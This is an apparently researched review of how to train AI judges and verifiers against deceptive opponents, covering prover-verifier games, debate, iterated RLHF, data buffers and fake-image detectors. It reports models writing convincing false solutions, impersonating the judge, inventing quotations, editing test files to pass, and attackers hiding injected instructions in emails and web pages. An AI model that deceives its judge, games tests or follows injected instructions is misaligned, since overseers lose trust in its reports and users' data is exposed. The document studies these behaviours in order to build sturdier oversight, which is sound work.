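In a second test, without a deceiver, the judge picked the highest-scoring solution from a set in which half were correct. Judges from later rounds picked a correct one more often, but each judge chose among solutions from its own round's honest answerer. Those answerers were also learning to write solutions that are easier to check, which may explain part of the improvement.

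Resistance carried over to other types of attack better in the main experiment than in a separate series. Judges from the main experiment also held out longer against deceivers trained with the two rewards that the judges had not trained against. For the separate series, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and trained one answerer purely for the judge's score until the answerer's accuracy collapsed. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint of that run to the next judge's data. Judges between 0.3% and 1% of the answerer's size gained most from this, while smaller and equal-sized ones gained less. When deceivers with the other two rewards attacked judges from this series, resistance rose in some rounds but not in others, so even training on a detailed record of past opponents did not reliably protect the judge from opponents with a different goal.

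### Why the mixture cannot take all the credit

Kirchner and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained only on the latest answerer, so their results don't show that the historical mixture alone caused the gain. Each new judge also trains on a more skilful deceiver than the previous judge did, which could make it more robust even if the older deceivers contributed nothing. A fair test would train two judges with the same restarts and amount of data, leave the older answerers out of one judge's mixture, and attack both judges with the same new deceivers.

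They tuned the mixture, setting the share given to each earlier round, at only one judge size (1/1,000), and they chose the shares based on whether robustness increased across rounds. The increase at that size is therefore partly a result of selection. Their need to tune the shares suggests that the mixture matters, but they do not report results for the shares they rejected.

Kirchner and colleagues also found evidence that a historical mixture is not enough. In another series, they used the stricter reward for training as well as for attack and kept the same mixing ratio. The number of steps the deceiver needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. The judges therefore became easier to fool for several rounds, even though they also trained on past deceivers. Kirchner and colleagues think this happened because of how different the two roles' solutions looked.

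### When the author predicts the label

Suppose the honest answerer is right 95% of the time and the deceiver 5% of the time. A judge that accepts everything from the honest answerer and rejects everything else is 95% accurate without checking any arithmetic. Adding nine more deceivers does not remove this shortcut if they are all nearly always wrong, because the judge still needs to recognise only the honest author. A larger population might make the judge more likely to learn the shortcut, since one honest style is easier to learn than the signs that give away ten deceivers. A judge that relies on it would probably reject correct solutions from an unfamiliar author and accept false ones from a good imitator.

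To see how easily a judge could learn this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the honest answerer's solutions from the deceiver's, using a new classifier for every 400 steps of the answerer's training. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

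The value came close to 1 by the end of training in the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the stricter reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. A deceiver trained with that reward quickly learned to give wrong answers but only slowly became convincing, so the honest answerer and the deceiver probably settled into different styles early. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the judge learns little about correctness from solutions written after this point.

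This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The two rewards differ in other ways besides how far they separate the roles, and cause and effect could be reversed. A judge that is already hard to fool forces the deceiver to write like the honest answerer, which would make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier was also very small, so a value near 0.5 does not rule out subtler differences that a larger judge could use.

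Balancing correct and incorrect solutions can weaken the shortcut, but how much depends on whether the developer balances the round as a whole or each role separately. In the example above, the round is already balanced as a whole, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, yet authorship still predicts the label 95% of the time. If the developer balances each role separately, half of each role's solutions are correct, so authorship no longer predicts the label. Kirchner and colleagues evidently balanced each round as a whole, since they report that correctness in the judge's data was strongly correlated with the role.

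The base model's solutions help because the same model wrote both the correct and the incorrect ones. In the example, the authorship rule is right 72.5% of the time if these solutions make up half of the data, and 86% of the time if newer answerers reduce their share to a fifth. A growing history can therefore strengthen the shortcut unless the two roles also become harder to tell apart, as they did in the main experiment.

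Balancing each role separately takes more sampling. A deceiver that is right 5% of the time has to write about 2,000 solutions to supply 100 correct ones, and most of the other 1,900 go unused. Earlier checkpoints of the same deceiver, which still get more answers right, would supply correct solutions with less sampling. Even perfect balance leaves some cues that give away false solutions. If the deceiver writes "Clearly" only when its solution is false, adding its correct solutions does not remove that cue.

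### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee also keep past rounds in the judge's data and restart the judge each round in their decoupled prover-verifier game. They store old outputs, so they only have to generate new ones each round. They don't describe balancing labels within sources, but their design weakens the authorship shortcut in another way.

Their honest answerer rewrites the solution of a separate model, the solver, and has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. On test problems the solver was right 57% of the time, and the rewritten version kept its answer in 99.8% of cases, so about 43% of the honest answerer's solutions are wrong. If the judge's data has the same proportions, with an even mix of the two roles and a deceiver that is always wrong, the authorship rule is about 78.5% accurate. Rejecting every solution would give 71.5%. To do much better, a judge has to find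 the honest answerer's mistakes, although recognising the deceiver still helps.

Kim and Lee ran eight rounds but give training curves for only the first two, and they did not test the finished judges against new deceivers. They also reproduced Kirchner and colleagues' original game with much smaller models. They stopped that run in round 4, when the deceiver could not match the honest answerer's scores after eight passes through the data. The judge may have become robust by then, but the deceiver may also have been weak, since it was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and its training adjusted only a small set of added weights. They also report no judge trained on the latest round alone, so their work does not show what the older rounds contribute.

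### Anthropic's debate experiment

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018, so that a weaker judge could supervise stronger models. Debate largely avoids the authorship shortcut when the same model argues both sides, because every transcript contains a case for the right answer and a case for the wrong one, both by the same author.

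Researchers at Anthropic and New York University later drafted an agenda that called for training the judge against varied opponents. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes its plan to train the judge extensively with "a fixed population of debaters" on questions with known answers, and the agenda also included self-play, in which the debaters train at the same time as the judge. The experiment that Radhakrishnan reports used only self-play. A single debater, which started from a version of Claude 2, argued both sides, and the judge trained on that debater's current arguments.

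The questions were about long passages that the debater could read but the judge could not. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and an automatic check marked which quotations came from the passage. Training used 1,586 questions and testing used another 500. For comparison, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions but saw only each question and its two possible answers.

| Training step | Judge's accuracy | Blind judge's accuracy | Difference in points |
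|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The judge gained 4.6 points while the blind judge gained nothing, which means the judge improved by reading the arguments better rather than by learning to guess from the questions. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily shift accuracy by two points, so the result at step 25 is weak evidence on its own. Each figure averages over debaters of several strengths, but they all come from the same training run. The table therefore shows that the judge improved against debaters from that run, not whether it improved against others.

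Radhakrishnan also examined how the judge's accuracy varied with the debaters' strength, measured by Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. Debaters became stronger through training, or by writing several arguments and submitting the one the judge found most convincing. When both sides were equally strong, the judge's accuracy did not clearly rise or fall as their strength increased. He had hoped it would rise, since better debaters should make the truth easier to see.

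When the two sides differed in strength, accuracy depended heavily on which side was stronger. The judge from step 50 handled these mismatches notably better than the earlier judges. This is the experiment's best sign of robustness, because the mismatches include cases where a strong debater argues for the false answer against a weak debater arguing for the true one. But the strong debaters were closely related to the one the judge had trained on.

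Testing the judge on unrelated debaters would raise a further problem, because an unfamiliar opponent may also be more skilful. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 answering models. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's errors tended to occur within consistent reasoning, while the weaker model often contradicted itself. A cross-play table for trained judges therefore needs outside opponents of similar skill, or an untrained judge as a baseline for each opponent's difficulty.

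As a next step, Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge and debater on many tasks, then freezing the judge and training a separate debater on a task that neither of them had seen. This would test the judge against an opponent that had adapted to it, when the judge could no longer adapt in response. But the opponent and the task would both change at once, so a poor result could be due to either.

### Later debate training with frozen judges

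Two later studies trained the debaters and kept the judge's weights fixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on transcripts from earlier research of debates by people and GPT-4 models. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates before this judge. Every test debate therefore came from a debater whose arguments the judge had never trained on.

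The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. The judge had not changed, so the gain came from more informative arguments. For instance, the trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues did not compare their judge with one trained only on human debaters or only on GPT-4, so the experiment cannot show whether mixing the two helped.

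Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent present. Training made the consultant more persuasive but did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy. Before training, the judge sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, even though it argued for the correct answer in half of the cases. They suspect this was because the consultant was less skilled than the writers in the judge's training data, or simply different from them. Here too, it is difficult to separate the effect of skill from that of unfamiliarity.

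Another test checked whether the debaters had merely learned the quirks of one judge. It compared each checkpoint's win rate under the trained judge with its win rate under GPT-4o, a different model that had not been trained as a judge. The two sets of win rates correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently found arguments that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. Such arguments seem to have worked less well when an opponent was present, even though the judge had learned nothing new.

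In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this protection under much heavier training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critic's argument that the solution was wrong, and the critic received more reward the more often the judge agreed. The answerer and critic shared the same weights.

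Without a critic, the answerer learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. The answerer's accuracy reached 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% when training used the true answers as the reward.

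These results concern variety among opponents only indirectly. The judge resisted deception better because it received help with each decision, and without a critic it would be as easy to fool as before. A changing opponent may still matter, since in preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the answerer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic and answerer need to train together.

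The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words controlled this, but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the answerer reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable. A frozen judge cannot learn from these tricks, so the designers have to block each one through the debate's rules. In Google DeepMind's account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something else prevents it.

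Kenton and colleagues made a cross-play table for debaters. They paired each answerer with critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. The answerer seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. Comparing debaters from such close points in training could miss a slow cycle, and it does not test the judge on debaters from outside the run.

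In a side experiment, they did train a judge. They used true labels to teach the critic's model to classify a fixed set of the answerer's solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. This shows that the model could spot these errors, but a judge trained against one unchanging answerer could easily specialise to that answerer.

### A judge trained on several debaters

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) did train its judge on arguments from more than one source. Its system, ScamCourt, decides whether an online video promotes a scam. One model argues both for the prosecution, which claims that the video does, and for the defence, which claims that it does not. The model is not told which side is correct, and the system automatically checks that the quotations and image references in its arguments exist.

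The judge's training data includes debates written by GPT-5.5 and debates from two smaller debaters. The researchers split the training videos in half, trained one of the smaller debaters on each half, and had it argue about the other half, so that neither could rely on memorised arguments. A quarter of the videos also appear without any debate. At test time, the judge receives arguments from a third debater, trained on both halves.

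Wang, Li and colleagues measured how often a misleading argument turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, both when the argument was presented alone and in a full debate where the other side could answer. The table shows the results for two underlying models, Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) and GLM-4.1V (9 billion).

| Judge | Qwen, argument alone | Qwen, full debate | GLM, argument alone | GLM, full debate |
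|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 8.5% | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Trained on videos without debates | 12.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| ScamCourt | 2.2% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Training on videos alone raised the Qwen judge's ordinary accuracy from 82.3% to 92.7%, but also made a single misleading argument more likely to fool it. Training on debates sharply reduced how often such arguments fooled both models, without lowering their accuracy.

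The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The middle row's judges were trained without arguments, so the improvement could come from practice with debates of any kind. No judges were trained only on GPT-5.5's debates or only on one smaller debater's. The two smaller debaters also share an architecture and a training method, and differ mainly in which videos they were given.

GPT-5.5 also wrote both the misleading test arguments and many of the training debates, so the judge may have recognised its way of arguing for a false conclusion. This familiarity is a concern because Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that most judges had difficulty with responses from models newer than those in their training data. Responses from older models were relatively easy for them.

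Wang, Li and colleagues also fixed the test arguments in advance. They generated three for each video and kept the one that most misled an untrained Qwen judge, but they did not train a deceiver against the finished ScamCourt judge. Without any debate training, some much larger models resisted these arguments better than the ScamCourt judges did. A misleading argument alone changed 0.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts and 0.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with 2.2% for the better of the two ScamCourt judges.

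## Should a judge keep all the old examples, a sample, or only the newest?

A developer who saves the outputs of past adversaries must decide how many to include in the next judge's training data. Kirchner and colleagues kept the total constant but published no comparison with other rules. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared such rules for reward models. Its results apply to judges of truth only by analogy, because these reward models learned which of two answers people would prefer. The policy earned reward for high scores whether or not its answers were true.

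In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the original model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Too much of this training leads to overoptimisation, where the policy writes answers that score well but aren't good. Iterated RLHF repeats the process with people comparing the newly trained policy's answers, so the next reward model trains on the kind of answer that exploited the last one.

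### Three rules for old data

After several rounds, the developer has several sets of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tested three ways to turn them into training data for the next reward model:

- **Newest only:** use the comparisons from the latest round and drop the rest.
- **Concatenation:** use every comparison from every round.
- **Fixed-size sample:** draw equally from every round, and keep the total the same as for a single round.

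Each round produced comparisons for 1,000 prompts. By the fourth and last round, the three rules therefore gave the reward model very different data.

| Rule | Newest comparisons | Older comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fixed-size sample | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Concatenation | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The models were tiny by current standards. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. Wolf and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of people. It chose the better answer in each comparison and scored the finished policies.

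To compare the data rules, the researchers restarted the reward model and the policy every round. Each reward model started from the same base model. Each policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but had only enough computing power to run the newest-only rule with four.

### What happened over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting model, which measures, in nats, how much the two models' outputs differ. A policy that has barely changed has had little chance to exploit the reward model, so weaknesses tend to appear at higher divergence.

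In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances under all three rules. Concatenation gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the fixed-size sample did only slightly better than using only the newest examples. The ranking was the same in the second round. Improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every rule.

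The small gap between using a fixed-size sample and keeping only the newest examples is the least certain part of the ranking, because one of the two was run with half as many seeds. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample in which each prompt appeared exactly once, and this made little difference.

Newest-only did well on another measure. Wolf and colleagues compared the distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the gold model's. In the fourth round, the two distributions stayed close throughout training under newest-only, but under concatenation they diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. The gold score of the finished policy is better evidence, though, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different answers.

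### Was it the history or the volume?

Concatenation adds older examples and also makes the training set larger. The table above helps to separate the two effects. Switching from newest-only to the fixed-size sample replaced three quarters of the new comparisons with old ones without changing the total, and this brought little gain. Switching from the fixed-size sample to concatenation quadrupled the total without changing each round's share, and this brought a larger gain. The amount of data therefore probably explains much of the improvement. Wolf and colleagues give the same explanation, citing an earlier finding that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimise.

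Reward models with more data also received more updates. Each trained for five passes through its data in batches of 32, which comes to about 625 updates with 4,000 comparisons and about 156 with 1,000. The extra updates alone could account for some of concatenation's advantage.

Replacing 750 new comparisons with 750 old ones in the fixed-size sample gave equal or slightly better results, so an old comparison seems to have been about as useful as a new one. When people supply the labels, that is a good reason to keep the old comparisons, because the developer has already paid for them.

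The experiment did not test a fourth rule, which would use 4,000 comparisons from the newest policy alone. If that rule did as well as concatenation, old data would help only by adding volume. This test is expensive when people have to make the comparisons. It would be cheap for a judge of mathematics solutions, because the developer could sample more solutions and have a program label each one by checking its final answer.

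Wolf and colleagues' set-up may also understate how much keeping old examples helps. It ran for only four rounds, which gave a policy little time to abandon a trick and come back to it. No policy was searching for tricks that an earlier reward model had caught but a later one missed. A deceiver that trains against the newest judge for many rounds has more opportunity to find them.

The usual argument for keeping only the newest examples is that a judge has to score the current policy's answers, so it should train on similar ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, recommends data from the latest checkpoints for this reason. However, the research it cites compares such data with public datasets that pool answers from many popular models. The book also uses "on-policy" loosely to cover data from the current family of models, which arguably includes a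 developer's own earlier checkpoints. Its advice therefore supports excluding other developers' data more than it supports discarding one's own older examples.

Keeping old data does not remove the need to limit how hard the policy optimises against the judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chat model, accumulating data from one version to the next. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released it, one measure of product use barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. These reward models predict how engaging a reply is, a much vaguer quality than correctness.

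### Combining old judges instead of old data

A developer can also keep the old reward models themselves. Wolf and colleagues trained one on each round's data and combined them in three ways. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights to make a single model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest reward model alone, and worse than concatenating the data. But with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to concatenation. Both require running every saved model on every answer, while averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

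Under the lowest-score method, an answer has to satisfy every saved judge. This can help catch lies, but it can also cause more true answers to be rejected. If four judges each wrongly rejected 5% of true answers, and their mistakes were independent, the method would reject 18.5% of them. Wolf and colleagues could not measure this effect, since their experiment had no true and false answers.

### A buffer of recent outputs and a reservoir

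In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the archive grew by one batch per round. Some newer systems update the judge at almost every training step, so the archive grows continuously and concatenating all the old examples soon becomes impractical.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a language model together with a discriminator that learns to distinguish the model's outputs from human ones. On a task such as fixing a bug, the model's reward for a fix that passes the tests is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. A fix that fails gets zero. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the tests, because its estimates for failing outputs cannot affect the reward.

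To prevent forgetting and cycling, Damani and colleagues keep the model's past outputs in two stores and draw half of the discriminator's machine-written examples from each. One is a first-in-first-out buffer of the most recent outputs. The other is a reservoir, an approximately uniform random sample of all the model's outputs so far that passed the tests.

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of past outputs in a fixed amount of space, even when the total number of outputs isn't known in advance.

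1. Outputs A and B arrive and fill it.
2. Output C arrives. It enters with probability 2/3 and, if it enters, replaces A or B at random. A therefore survives with probability 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and so does B.
3. Output D arrives. It enters with probability 2/4 and again replaces one of the two at random. Whatever is in the reservoir survives this step with probability 3/4, so A is still there with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

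The same calculation gives 1/2 for B and C, and D also has a probability of 1/2. In general, a reservoir with $m$ places accepts the $n$th output with probability $m/n$, and every output so far then has an $m/n$ chance of being in it.

Using the two stores together favours recent outputs but keeps some old ones. Suppose training has gone through ten equally long stages and the first-in-first-out buffer covers only the last. The discriminator then gets 55% of its machine-written examples from the newest stage and 5% from each of the nine earlier ones. In the two-style example from the theory, training selected the generalist only if more than 10% of the lies were in the old style. A style the deceiver used in only one early stage would make up 5% of the examples and fall short of that threshold, while one used in three would make up 15% and pass it. The reservoir represents each style in proportion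 to how long the deceiver used it, regardless of how dangerous the style is.

Damani and colleagues report a case in which old examples of a trick would be worth keeping. Around step 30 of training on an arithmetic task, the model began editing the test file to pass the tests, but then this cheating almost disappeared. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as machine-written. The cheating outputs passed the edited tests, so they would have entered both stores, and the reservoir could have kept some of them in the training data long after the model had mostly stopped cheating.

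The main paper's experiments vary the discriminator's input and how the two rewards combine, but they do not remove either store, so the stores' contribution is unknown. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length despite the stored past outputs, which suggests a limit to what the stores can do. The length of the model's stories also swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead hid most of the information about length and made training more stable.

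They also update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, which could make the reservoir less useful. A discriminator that still recognises current outputs but has forgotten older ones would pass this check and miss the training that could help it recognise them again. Testing it on a sample from the reservoir would reveal the problem.

### What happens without the history

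Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, removed the history, and it made a large difference. Their method trains a model from expert answers alone, without a program to check correctness. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic receives that answer alongside an expert's and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks the policy's answer.

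Half of the critic's training pairs use answers from the current batch, and the other half come from a buffer of all the policy's earlier answers. Cai and colleagues added this buffer because the policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, removing one component of the method at a time. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Removing the buffer lowered accuracy to 35.4%, the largest drop for any of the five components they tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same expert answers reached 35.7%, so without the buffer the adversarial method had no advantage over a much simpler one.

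Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference is a little more than twice its standard error. These margins come from resampling the test questions and do not cover variation between training runs. The test also measures the policy's accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that the critic became harder to fool. Even with the buffer, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated when a larger model learned to write poetry with the full method, although the poems improved overall.

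Old data thus mattered much more here than in Wolf and colleagues' fixed-size comparison. The length of training may explain part of this, since Cai and colleagues' policy adapted to its critic at every step and had many chances to return to an old trick. The labels also differ. Wolf and colleagues' reward models learned which answer was better, and what makes an answer good changes little from round to round. Cai and colleagues' critic learned which answer the expert wrote, which it can do by spotting habits that change as the policy trains.

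A judge trained on labels of correctness can still learn to recognize who wrote an answer instead of whether it is correct, as the authorship shortcut in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment showed. Old examples should matter most to a judge that relies on such cues. If so, a large loss of accuracy after removing them would be a sign that the judge had learned little about correctness.

### Saving the opponents themselves

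Stored outputs never change, so they cannot exploit weaknesses that appeared in the judge after the deceiver wrote them. A saved deceiver can still write new lies and, if it sees the judge's reactions, adjust them. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) saves opponents in this way. It is only an analogy for judge training, because its defender is an agent that carries out tasks rather than giving verdicts. The agent uses tools to read web pages and emails, and the attacker hides instructions in that text to make the agent leak data or take other unauthorised actions.

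Attacker and defender start from the same 9-billion-parameter model and train together. Zhang and colleagues divide the attacked episodes as follows:

- 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender;
- 25% pair a saved attacker with the current defender;
- 25% pair the current attacker with a saved defender;
- 10% pair the current defender with attacks from fixed templates.

Only current models learn, so saved attackers supply a third of the attacked episodes that train the defender.

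Each side has room for four saved opponents. The system saves a new candidate every ten versions and periodically refills the four places, favouring candidates that have earned high rewards across seven task areas. Unlike a reservoir, which ignores quality, this method focuses training on opponents that are still hard to beat. But it tends to drop attackers that the defender has learned to beat. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this by giving every saved policy a minimum probability.

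To isolate the effect of history, Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of the system and tested each version's defender on the same 1,187 attacks. The last column of the table below shows how often each version's attacker succeeded against the original, untrained defender.

| Who trained against saved opponents | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success against the original defender |
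|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Defender only | 28.0% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.5% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

The second row is the closest equivalent of a historical mixture for a judge. Its defender stopped only six more attacks than the one trained without history, which could easily be chance. The defender improved slightly more when the attacker practised on saved defenders, probably because this produced a stronger attacker. Even with history on both sides, the defender stopped only 25 more attacks than with none. Each row comes from a single training run, and the versions also differ in how many episodes trained each side. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the first and last versions with three seeds and found a similar gap (28.1% against 25.8%), but they reused the same trained models,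 so the result does not show whether a second training run would produce a similar gap.

Saved attackers helped much more in a later stage. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models carry out tasks under attack, kept the attempts in which the model finished the task and resisted the attack, and fine-tuned the co-trained defender to imitate them. With the same two models and amount of data, 9.0% of test attacks on the resulting defender succeeded when the training attacks came from fixed templates, compared with 0.3% when they came from saved attackers. This compares trained attackers with templates, so it doesn't show whether older attackers add anything to the newest one. The test attacker came from the same co-training run as the saved attackers, so some of the improvement may be specialisation against that run's attackers.

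## How much does each additional adversary add, and do trained adversaries stay different?

The value of an extra adversary depends on how much it differs from those already in the training data. Adversaries saved from one training run often resemble one another, so an archive of twenty may teach a judge little more than an archive of three. A population of separately trained adversaries can have the same problem, because several may find the same trick.

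### Three ways to count

The simplest count is the number of adversaries. A developer can also group adversaries by something they share, such as an architecture or a trick, and count the kinds. The effective number goes further and discounts near-duplicates, by taking account of how evenly the training data is spread over the kinds. If kind $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the data, the effective number is

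$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The effective number equals the number of kinds when all kinds have equal shares, and it falls towards 1 as one kind's share approaches 100%.

Suppose ten deceivers each supply a tenth of the lies. Seven write nearly identical lies, and the other three each have their own style. That makes four kinds of deceiver, with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The entropy is 0.94, so the effective number is 2.6. If the developer adds ten more deceivers that all use the common style, the number of deceivers doubles but the effective number drops to 1.8.

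The result depends on how the developer groups the deceivers, because the formula treats any two as either identical or completely different. A developer who counted every new wording as a new kind would get an effective number of 10 for the original ten.

### Thousands of image generators

The best evidence on larger numbers of adversaries comes from detectors of generated images, an analogy for judges of truth. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) collected 4,763 image generators from a model-sharing site. All appear to be latent diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step while working on a compressed version of it. Many are adaptations of a single model, Stable Diffusion, so the experiment doesn't show how many independently trained generators of one architecture a detector needs.

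Park and Owens trained detectors on images from 3 to 3,333 of these generators, keeping the total at 100,000 images. For each number of generators, they trained detectors on ten randomly drawn sets. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. The gains were largest on other kinds of generators, including GANs, even though the training images came only from latent diffusion models.

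Because the total number of images is fixed, more generators means fewer images from each: about 33,000 with 3 generators, 100 with 1,000 and 30 with 3,333. The flattening could therefore have come from having too few images per generator. That seems unlikely, because in another of their experiments there was little benefit beyond about 27,000 images in total, or 27 per generator with 1,000 generators.

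That experiment compared 1,000 randomly chosen generators with the 10 most popular ones, using the same number of images for both. Detectors trained on images from the 1,000 generators were better at every data size. Popular generators may differ from random ones in other ways, so the number of generators might not explain the whole gap, but the result agrees with the first experiment.

The gap was wider in accuracy than in average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, regardless of its threshold for calling an image fake. A detector trained on few generators can therefore rank unfamiliar fakes fairly well but still classify many as real because its threshold is wrong for them. A judge that has to accept or reject each answer would have the same problem. Its developer could correct the threshold with examples from the new deceiver, but wouldn't have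 any before deployment.

### Number against kind

Park and Owens also chose 19 generators by hand to cover several architectures. They compared detectors trained on these 19 with detectors trained on all 4,763 latent diffusion models, testing them on commercial image generators that were in neither set. Training on the 19 worked about as well, with fewer than half as many images (774,000 against 1.9 million). Training on both sets together worked better than training on either alone.

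On this test, one generator from the mixed set helped about as much as 250 from the uniform set. This ratio is rough, because each of the 19 supplied about a hundred times as many images as each of the others. The test may also have favoured the uniform set. When Park and Owens used their detector's internal features to guess the architecture behind commercial images, most appeared to come from latent diffusion models or GANs.

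The combined training set shows how much the three counts can differ. It has 4,782 generators of four kinds: 4,766 latent diffusion models, 12 GANs, 3 diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and 1 of another type. The effective number of kinds, counted by generators, is only 1.03. Going from 3 to 1,000 latent diffusion models still clearly helped, although that figure alone would imply that nearly all of them are redundant. Grouping generators by architecture misses the differences that mattered, which could include how each generator resizes and compresses images.

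Training on many generators doesn't guarantee an accurate detector either. Park and Owens trained a detector on an older collection of 1,000 images from each of 140 generators, and it reached only 56% accuracy on their main test set, where chance is about 50%. A detector that other researchers trained on 1.4 million images from just 8 generators reached 82%. The 140-generator collection had a tenth as many images, and its generators may also have been less like those in the test. Park and Owens's best detector reached 89%.

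### When a second source did not help

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) reached a more pessimistic result in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. A standard classifier trained on real photographs and fakes from one GAN caught around 60% of the fakes from two other GANs but only 3% of those from a latent diffusion model. It correctly labelled 99.6% of real photographs. Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink" because the classifier had learned the marks left by the GAN it was trained on and labelled everything without them as real.

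After training on fakes from both the GAN and the latent diffusion model, the classifier did well on these two sources but still did poorly on generators it had not seen, including Glide, another diffusion model.

Two sources may be too few to make a classifier generalise. It can learn the marks of generators A and B, reject any image that has either, and send everything else to the sink. With a thousand generators, it would have to learn a thousand sets of marks, and learning a feature that many fakes share becomes the easier way to lower the loss. This is the same choice between specialising and generalising as in the two-style example, but with enough styles to make specialising harder.

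Differences in training may also matter. Park and Owens distorted their training images more heavily, with random cropping, resizing, rotation and compression, which can erase faint marks. But they used the same training procedure throughout their experiment on the number of generators, so the distortions cannot explain why more generators helped. Neither group increased the number of sources from one to two to a thousand while keeping everything else fixed, which would settle the question.

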